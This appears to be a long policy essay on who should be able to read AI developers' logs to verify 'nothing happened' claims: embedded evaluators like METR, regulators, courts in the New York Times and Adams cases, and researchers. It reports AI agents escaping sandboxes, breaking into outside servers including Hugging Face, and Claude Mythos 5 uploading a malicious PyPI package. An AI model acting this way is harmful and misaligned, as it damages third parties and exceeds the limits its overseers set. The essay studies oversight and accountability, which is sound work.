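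Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when the cuts were large. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, some developers have accepted terms far more generous than METR's.

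The remaining controls limited what METR could publish in its assessment of 5 November. METR could share its main conclusions freely, including its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

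METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, which is much broader than the "narrow" categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. The work had begun in August, so older terms may have governed it, and Anthropic may have less power to redact future assessments. Jurkovic and colleagues, whose October review also predated the new arrangement, said they expected different terms in future. METR's next published assessment under the October terms will help show whether the redactions are narrower in practice.

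Defenders of the confidential approach can reply that it worked. Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion uncomfortable for the company, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, suggested that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds by July. Readers also learned how much evidence was missing. Without the redaction statement, they might have assumed they were seeing all of it.

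However, METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain what to make of it. An evaluator's word is least useful when the evidence is this ambiguous. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the general point six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outside scientists have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks scientists should not have to trust them to make the right call on hard scientific questions, and should be able to read the evidence and disagree. Publishing it would also help the public tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

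On Cotra's distinction, confidential reading seems to suit some claims of absence better than others. Someone who reads the commands can usually tell whether an agent broke into a stranger's server, so an honest evaluator who reports "we read these transcripts and found two more break-ins" has told the public most of what it needs. But whether a company has found no obstacle to ever faster progress is a matter of judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the lack of any observed bottleneck among METR's main conclusions, and regrets that Anthropic redacted material on that point. Readers therefore have the evaluator's claim of absence but cannot see the evidence for it.

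A redaction statement may not list every redaction. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned only redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed some supporting details without any note. A redaction statement also doesn't cover evidence that the company never put in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, but the report under review relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not assess whether leaving out the underlying material was justified.

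An evaluator can assess a company's redactions better when it sees both the redacted and unredacted versions. Anthropic gave METR both drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR again read an unredacted risk report and judged Anthropic's cuts against four criteria, the first of which was their scope. The equivalent for raw logs would be a statement of which logs the evaluator requested, which it received and how it searched them. A company could hardly call that statement a trade secret, and readers could use it to judge how far to trust a finding that nothing went wrong.

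### Trade secrets

The companies' main objection is that evaluators might leak. Reuters' sources said the companies feared that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable. METR, a fairly small nonprofit, has had confidential dealings with five competitors (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), and a thief who could not get into any of them might try METR instead.

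Attackers have already targeted the evaluator METR. In March 2026 they stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. In May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, and it described both incidents as near misses. Outsiders have to trust METR's assurance that nothing leaked, which is the same kind of claim that access to logs is meant to check.

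METR limits who knows what by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality (METR 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. METR seems to apply these limits in practice. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that she had not seen the unredacted version of the November assessment, although her colleagues had written it.

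The companies have discussed going further, by having their own staff watch embedded evaluators at work and by barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would reduce leaks but weaken the checking. Employees might be less willing to talk in front of a minder, who would also see which logs an evaluator opened. The company would then know where to look first if it wanted to remove something awkward. A record of the evaluators' activity that only a third party could open would deter theft without giving the company that information.

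The ban on working at two companies at once is easier to defend, at least for individuals. Applied to whole organisations, it would quickly use up the small supply of qualified evaluators and make comparisons between companies harder. The Frontier Risk Report required one organisation to examine four developers in the same month, and even then METR tried not to invite comparisons between them.

Even perfect security would leave another problem. A person who knew of the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that the information a company considers most valuable can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The November assessment is an extreme case, since a study of how fast a company is improving its models is almost entirely about commercial secrets.

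Incident logs should reveal fewer trade secrets than evidence about research speed. They consist largely of an agent's commands, the replies from other machines and the agent's reasoning in between. A competitor would learn little from reading that an agent had guessed a password. The chain of thought is more sensitive, because a rival could train a model on large amounts of it, but an evaluator can describe it or quote a few lines without publishing the rest. OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face breach fits this, since METR's redaction statement lists no important cuts beyond those marked in the text. This is only one case, and OpenAI was under heavy public pressure at the time, but it suggests that trade secrets are a better reason to withhold evidence about research speed than evidence about incidents.

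Companies also sometimes apply the objection too broadly. It is a reason to keep logs from the public and from competitors, but not, by itself, from someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement, works on a company laptop and cannot take the files home.

### Money, staff and the power to leave

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. If Accenture counts as a new firm, Anthropic may also have the right to approve Accenture's reports, which would weaken its position as an auditor.

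METR avoids the problem of fees because donations fund it. In August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it needs access, which only the companies can give, and it concedes that this affects its work. In the Frontier Risk Report it wrote that the need for good relationships had influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and had led it to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, though it stands by its conclusions.

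Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The social ties bear more on how far METR should be trusted with judgement calls than on whether it would conceal a break-in. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic also count against the idea that Anthropic controls it.

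The objection about staffing is harder to answer for logs. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks have about 1,100 hours, enough to read around 13,200 transcripts at five minutes each. Google DeepMind's analysis of its coding agents covered a million tasks. Suppose the evaluators read transcripts from 13,200 of those tasks, chosen at random, recognised every incident they saw, and found none. By a standard rule of thumb, the highest incident rate still plausible at 95% confidence is three divided by the sample size. That is about one task in 4,400, so the full million could still contain about 230 incidents.

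Evaluators would therefore have to use AI models to search the rest, and the result would depend on how many of the incidents those models found, as it does for the developer. An outside search would still be useful if it used different models and instructions, since it would be less likely to miss the same incidents. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second evaluator could catch errors in the first one's work by running the same search on the same logs, but only if the company also gave that evaluator access.

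Gyges' most fundamental point is about authority. Amodei and Anthropic have compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR, and the announced terms do not oblige it to keep METR on after a damaging report.

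## The view that public authorities should be able to demand the logs

A developer that invites evaluators can limit what they read, or stop inviting them. People who hold this view think only a legal power changes that. If a company refuses an authority's demand, the authority can fine it or take it to court, while an outside evaluator such as METR can only publish a complaint. In 2026 legislators in Washington and London asked developers for records without using any such power, and the results of those requests are probably the best argument for having one.

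### Requests that a company could refuse

On 10 August 2026, 22 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Dario Amodei about the three break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed in July. Their letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) asked Anthropic to release the logs publicly and to answer 17 questions by 24 August. Several questions concerned undisclosed incidents. The members asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its sandbox, and how many of those events Anthropic had reported to anyone. They also asked whether there had been other break-ins, and "on what basis" Anthropic assured "that no comparable incident remains undiscovered."

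Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs, starting on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own break-in. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented what the models did. It also described follow-up experiments on what the models had believed, but it did not send the logs.

In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" because Anthropic had not said how often its models had left their sandboxes, whether the three incidents were the only ones, or which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company found a fourth incident in August. The complaint about coverage was a good one, because it is hard to judge coverage from the number of runs searched without knowing how many runs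 there were. Casar added that nobody outside Anthropic could test its assurance about safeguards while it withheld the logs. The letter also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and whose job it was to read them.

Casar set a new deadline of 15 September. No direct reply to the second letter seems to be public. Anthropic had promised an in-depth analysis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its much larger search, published in September, addressed the question of other incidents, but Anthropic decided when and how to answer, and it still kept the logs.

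An exchange with OpenAI went much the same way. OpenAI referred the members to its own report, a conference talk and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. The investigators could not see all of the models' output and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the message boards that agents had been using since May and the reported compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. An authority with the legal power to demand logs could have asked for those from outside that period.

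Rep. Greg Casar could not demand the logs. House committees can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands, but the majority party controls the committees, and everyone who signed the letter to Anthropic belonged to the minority. In another letter, which Casar's office published the same day, members asked the Speaker to schedule hearings with the companies' chief executives. The Next Web reported no sign at the time that the Speaker had acted. Even Andy Ogles, a Republican who chaired a relevant subcommittee, began with a request. He and the subcommittee's senior Democrat asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026).

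Casar's request also had a weakness, because it asked for the logs to be published. The raw log of a successful hack may contain a working method of attack and details of the victim's systems, so a company has decent reasons not to publish it. As with trade secrets, those reasons are weaker when the recipient will keep the log confidential.

On 27 November a British MP, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. He leads the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in the House of Commons. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne would accept the missing material in another form and also wanted the basis for each redaction.

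Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, giving the same commercial reasons as for the original redactions. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied the same day that reasons for not publishing something do not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

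METR's assessment is about research speed and is not a raw log, so a refusal here doesn't prove that Anthropic would withhold an incident log from the committee. But it shows the limits of a redaction statement. Legislators learned from METR's note that important evidence was missing, but the note gave them no way to get it. Byrne's committee has formal power to send for papers, but the Commons has not fined anyone for defying it since 1666, and Anthropic is an American company.

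The British government's own testers at UK AISI are in a similar position, with no legal power to make companies share their models, and rely on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. The institute did test a version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, before its release, but again at the company's discretion. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers for model access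 and the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

### Powers that already exist

Some authorities can already demand records. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the widest power over frontier developers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require a developer of general-purpose models to hand over the documentation the Act requires it to keep, plus any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model, if necessary with access to the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses, or that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

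These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The AI Office's investigation of OpenAI is an early test of them.

The AI Office could ask Anthropic Casar's question about sandbox escapes, since Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to track serious incidents and to assess and reduce the risks from their models. A company with $10 billion in sales could then be fined up to $300 million for leaving out half of the cases. Because negligence can also be fined, the company would have a reason to search properly before it answers. But the company would still do the searching. Neither article lets officials enter a company's offices and copy its servers, and the testing power covers what a model can do now, not what it did in May. To check the answer, the AI Office would have to demand the logs themselves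 as "information" and read them.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI and was reportedly seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC has long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it to consumers, so it could ask how a company had searched for problems before making a statement such as "no misuse detected". This rule would be harder to apply to a technical risk report that few consumers read.

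California has a third route through its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. The suit alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Discovery would let the state's lawyers demand records and question staff under oath. They could probably get records from further back than METR did, because to show that the attack was foreseeable, the state will want to know what OpenAI had seen before July, including the escapes in May.

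| | EU AI Office | FTC | California, in its lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it demand? | Information needed to judge compliance with the AI Act; access to the model | Documents, written answers and testimony on possible unfair or deceptive practices | Records and testimony relevant to the lawsuit |
| Who would read the logs? | Officials and any experts they appoint | The agency's staff | The state's lawyers and their experts |
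| What if the company refuses? | A fine | The FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply | The judge can order it to comply and penalise it if it does not |
| When might the public learn something? | If the Commission publishes a decision | If the FTC sues or settles | If either side uses the evidence in open court |

All three authorities acted only after someone had disclosed an incident, which limits how useful their powers are for checking a claim that nothing happened. An FTC investigator or a state lawyer needs a reason to start asking, and a company with a clean public record gives them none. The AI Office is better placed because it supervises the developers continuously and does not have to wait for a breach. Secrecy also limits what outsiders learn. If the FTC closed its inquiry without action, they could not tell whether it had read the logs and found nothing or had never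 asked for them.

### The American proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they would go toward giving the government access to the logs.

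The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would come closest to giving public authorities this power by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have official standing like that of bank examiners, which METR lacks. Their value for checking claims that nothing went wrong would depend on whether they could open any log they chose or only those the company offered. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

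Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator with that power could hold up a release until it had seen the test logs it wanted. But this gives it leverage only when the company has something to release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials who found something alarming in a log would have none to enforce, although they could still try to block the model.

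The White House has taken a softer approach. Under its voluntary September accord with developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before they know which standards to apply. Because the accord is voluntary and each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement has the same weakness as embedded evaluators. The auditors might read the logs, but the accord gives public authorities no right to them.

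### Leaks and private conversations

Companies fear that officials would leak what they read, and there is a precedent. Six4Three, an American app company that was suing Facebook, had internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. In November 2018 a House of Commons committee made the company's founder hand them over while he was visiting London. The committee published about 250 pages of them the next month, judging that the public interest justified it. Anthropic's lawyers may well have this case in mind when Byrne offers confidentiality.

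A specialist regulator has less reason to publish logs than a committee of politicians, and the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. But a government archive of successful AI attacks would be an attractive target for hackers. Regulators could reduce that risk by reading logs on the company's premises and copying only what they need as evidence.

A more serious worry is that a general power to demand raw logs could become a surveillance power, because the logs of public products contain private conversations. This risk depends on which claim the authority is checking. The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in tests that involved no customers, so an authority could demand every test transcript without reading any private conversations. Checking a claim that no customer misused a model would need much tighter rules, such as anonymised samples or a judge's approval.

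### Who controls the regulator

A government could use access to logs to punish a company it dislikes, and events in 2026 make this a practical concern. In June the Trump administration used its powers over exports to impose sweeping restrictions on Anthropic's latest models. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reports that House members of both parties asked why, and whether rival companies should expect the same. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, PBS News, 2026). The three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department too.

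One reply is that the administration restricted Anthropic's models without any statutory right to the company's logs. Without the power to demand logs, officials could still punish a company, but they would do so with less information. It would also help if the body that reads the logs could not itself block a model. Courts provide some protection too, since a company can ask a judge to narrow an FTC demand. And a company that faces regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington is less exposed to the politics of any one of them, though it will complain, with some justification, about answering the same questions three times.

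Some officials have the opposite fear. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that White House adviser David Sacks and others dismiss the push for oversight as "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading developers want rules that protect their lead. That criticism may be fair for a licensing system or a negotiated pause, but it doesn't fit a duty to hand over logs well, because that duty would burden the leaders most. Olson also describes industry sceptics who reject METR as an evaluator because of its ties to Anthropic. They should find a public authority more attractive.

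### Staff

Reading logs takes skilled people, and governments pay them less than AI companies do. Still, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with attracting top technical talent despite the lower salaries, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But UK AISI is unusual, and even a well-staffed office would face the same problem with the volume of logs as METR.

An authority could have outside experts read some of the logs. The AI Act already allows such experts to take part in evaluations, and a similar rule for logs would let an organisation like METR work under a public mandate, with access that the company could not withdraw. An authority could also order the company to run a search it specifies and hand over every match, with a penalty for cheating. The authority would then need only a few people who know what to search for, and perhaps a random sample of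 the remaining transcripts to estimate how much the search missed.

### Self-incrimination

A company has almost no legal basis for withholding logs on the ground that they may be used as evidence against it. The US Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* in 1906 that corporations cannot claim the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. In EU competition cases, the Court of Justice ruled in *Orkem* in 1989 that a company need not give answers that amount to admitting a breach, but must hand over documents that already exist, as logs do. Individual executives in the United States can still refuse to testify against themselves, which may affect the FTC's demands for testimony but not for logs.

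Supporters of this view worry more about the practical effect, because the candour argument applies here too. A company that expects officials to read its logs has a reason to record less and delete sooner. Leniency for companies that report early doesn't encourage them to keep logs of runs that nobody has examined. For those runs, a power to demand logs has to come with a duty to create and keep them. Similarly, air accident investigators can take custody of a flight recorder only because the law requires the airline to carry one.

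## The view that affected people, researchers and the public should see the logs

Outside evaluators and regulators read the logs on other people's behalf. Supporters of wider access think that affected people should be able to read the logs themselves, and that researchers and the public should see as much as privacy allows.

One of their arguments is that a company that an agent broke into, or a family whose relative died after months of talking to a chatbot, has more reason to keep reading the logs than METR or a regulator does. METR needs a developer's goodwill for its next project, and a regulator has other cases waiting. Affected people may also recognise things that an evaluator would miss. A newspaper would know its own sentences when a chatbot repeats them, and Hugging Face could compare the agents' transcripts with what its own servers recorded in July.

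The other part of the argument is that an incident is less likely to be missed when more people read the logs. If each reader has a 30% chance of spotting an incident, ten independent readers will all miss it less than 3% of the time. Real readers are not fully independent, but a journalist and a security researcher probably differ more in what they look for than two employees of the same evaluator do.

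People can ask for logs only if they know they were affected, and often they don't, as with Anthropic's break-ins. So giving logs only to people with a known grievance would leave out some of those with the best claim to see them.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Courts can already force a developer to show its logs to the people suing it. The best-documented example is the copyright suit that *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI in December 2023. Several other publishers brought similar suits. They allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT repeats the articles to users (known as regurgitation). Within two weeks of the *Times* suit, OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug". That is close to claiming that it doesn't happen, and ChatGPT's conversation logs could be used to check the claim.

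OpenAI was deleting some of those logs. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. Her order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025), applied even to conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to erase. For most accounts, the duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

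Meanwhile, the two sides negotiated a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million, but settled for the 20 million that OpenAI had offered. According to a brief filed that December (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI gave the publishers a list of metadata, such as the date of each conversation, and they chose nearly 20 million conversations from it. OpenAI then decompressed these and ran software over them to remove names, contact details and identifying numbers. The publishers' control over the selection matters because a developer that picks its own sample can leave out conversations that reflect badly on it. A random sample of 20 million would also be large enough, because if it contained no regurgitation, the true rate would very likely be below one conversation in six million.

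OpenAI objected to handing over the whole sample. It wanted to search for the publishers' text, hand over the matches, and use automatic classifiers to describe the rest. By its reading of the publishers' own estimates, only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample. OpenAI's proposal would have protected users' privacy much better, but the publishers would have seen only the matches and couldn't have checked how many relevant conversations the search missed.

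In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million logs, citing a case in which Anthropic was handing over five million conversations to music publishers. District judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, rejecting both the privacy objection and OpenAI's alternative, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Besides removing identifying details, OpenAI could mark the logs as confidential, so that only a limited group bound by the court's protective order could read them. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says its access controls were designed to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant conversations.

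Before the first delivery, in December 2025, OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a more readable version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before it installed a filter against regurgitation. According to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026), the parties were to discuss privacy safeguards for these conversations in a confidential settlement conference.

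In July the publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it already had tools to do so. They also say that OpenAI deleted or replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had chosen, and that too few of the replacements were ones in which ChatGPT had fetched articles live from the web. OpenAI opposed the release of 78 million of the additional conversations for months, then told the publishers in May 2026 that these had been available since April 2025 on a machine set up for inspecting training data. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to impose other penalties for lost evidence. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and to avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI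 says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

In September OpenAI asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation in the sample of 20 million conversations. According to OpenAI's brief, the experts for the *Times* and the Daily News group arrived at a rate equivalent to about 22. The two sides' experts therefore searched the same logs and got almost the same number, which would not have been possible with only a summary from OpenAI. OpenAI repeated its figure in October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), so the court had apparently not yet barred it from using the sample. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*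 (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling in early November.

The main dispute about the number is now whether the sample represents what ChatGPT did. The missing tenth probably makes little difference. If those two million conversations had contained ten times as much regurgitation as the rest, they would have added about 24 cases, and the rate would still be below one conversation in 400,000. The conversations that OpenAI deleted before anyone drew a sample are a more serious gap. The publishers put these in the billions and say they include chats that users had deleted or told ChatGPT not to save. Someone using ChatGPT to get around a paywall might well do either. The figure of 24 also counts only verbatim copies, so it would miss a close paraphrase of an article.

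Few affected people could litigate for logs as the publishers did, through at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences before they asked for penalties. The public has learned fairly little from the case, since much of what OpenAI's witness admitted is redacted in the public version of the publishers' motion. Discovery gives the logs to whoever is suing, and everyone else has to rely on the parties' lawyers to describe them.

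### A killing in Connecticut

A family may want one person's complete record, which is a much smaller request. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had posted hours of video online of his conversations with ChatGPT, which encouraged his belief that people were conspiring against him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had directed these delusions at his mother.

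According to the complaint, OpenAI had declined to give the estate the full conversation history. The posted videos contain no specific discussion of killing Adams, but Soelberg decided what to post, so they are weak evidence of what the remaining conversations contain. OpenAI could presumably check them in an afternoon. It is unclear whether the estate has since obtained the rest.

OpenAI has itself argued that the full record matters. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. When they sued, OpenAI objected that their complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. That reasonable point applies equally to Adams's estate, which had only the parts that Soelberg had selected. The Raines had the transcripts because they could open their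 son's phone, but Adams was not the user, so her estate depended on OpenAI or a court for the full record.

The privacy objection is weaker here than in the *Times* case. The estate wanted one dead man's conversations, many of which he had published himself, and a judge could keep the rest confidential.

### One transcript out of seven

A developer can also publish a log voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic released the transcript of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Anthropic said it released the transcript to let others build on its analysis.

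Anthropic had by then changed its mind about whether Claude's stated belief that it was in a simulation explained its actions. Readers can now judge this for themselves by looking at what the model saw before each action. They can also adapt one of Anthropic's tests by showing the outputs of the model's tools to a different model or to a network engineer. In Anthropic's version, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw one output at a time, without the preceding context, and were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident.

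The transcript also lets readers check some claims that something did not happen. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions or to coordinate with other agents. One counterexample in the transcript would refute either claim. But the claims cover all seven runs in the four incidents that Anthropic found, and readers have the transcript of only one run. For the other six, they must trust Anthropic or the investigation that it has asked METR to do.

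Anthropic released the run it considered most worrying, so it can hardly be accused of choosing a flattering one, but a single run can still mislead. In another of the incidents, an internal research model attacked outside systems but stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the model from various points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, so someone who read only the original transcript might mistakenly think the model was fairly careful.

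Outsiders would struggle to check Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 incident. The incident happened without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released models, and an outsider would normally have to use a model that has them. A transcript also leaves out the model's internal activity, which Anthropic examined for signs that the model's statements did not match its internal state. Finally, readers cannot tell from a published transcript whether there were further incidents in the logs that Anthropic kept.

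### Access for researchers

Researchers usually have no lawsuit or incident to point to. They want to study how people use AI products in general, and developers' own statistics are often all they have. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, sets out three ways to improve on this.

One option is data donation, in which users give researchers their own chat histories. Developers could add a button for this, or researchers could build browser extensions that work without the developer's permission. Nicholas wants lawmakers to protect such extensions. Zeve Sanderson and Joshua Tucker, whom Nicholas cites, also called for donated data in 2024. Data donation can work on a fairly large scale. WildChat, a public dataset, contains about a million conversations from people who were offered free use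 of ChatGPT if they agreed to share what they wrote.

Nicholas warns that donors may not be typical users. How much this matters depends on what the developer claims is absent. If a developer says its chatbot does not give dangerous medical advice, a thousand donated conversations could easily prove it wrong, because people who received such advice have no reason to hide it. But criminals have little reason to donate, so those conversations would hardly test a claim of "no misuse detected".

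Nicholas also proposes that developers publish reports on how people use their products in areas such as health care and education. These reports carry little privacy risk, but developers choose the categories and methods, and Nicholas acknowledges that they may do so in their own interest.

CDT's most ambitious proposal is direct access to chat logs, either by letting researchers read them or by running searches on the researchers' behalf. Nicholas recommends only pilot programmes, because technical protections may not reduce the privacy risk enough to justify more. Chat logs also lack context. A user who asks for an email demanding an unpaid debt may be planning a fraud, or may just find it awkward to ask a friend for money. Even with perfect access, researchers would disagree about how many such conversations to count as misuse.

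The EU's Digital Services Act already compels this kind of access for social media. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can object that it does not have the data, or that access would expose trade secrets or create security problems, but it must then suggest an alternative. Researchers must make their results available to the public free of charge.

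Under this system, unlike METR's arrangements, the company does not choose who reads its data and cannot withdraw access after an unwelcome finding. But researchers have been able to request non-public data only since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Enforcement began with an easier duty, to let researchers collect data that is already public. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were making this too burdensome. That December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. If platforms resist sharing even public posts, AI developers will probably resist sharing private conversations.

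The law would also need changes before it could help much in checking claims that nothing went wrong. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, about 120 million monthly users in the EU, were well above the threshold for designation. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, and researchers must explain in advance which data they need and why, which is hard to do for an incident that nobody knows about. A request for a random sample of logs would fit these rules better, if regulators accepted "nobody has checked" as a reason.

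### What privacy protections leave to contest

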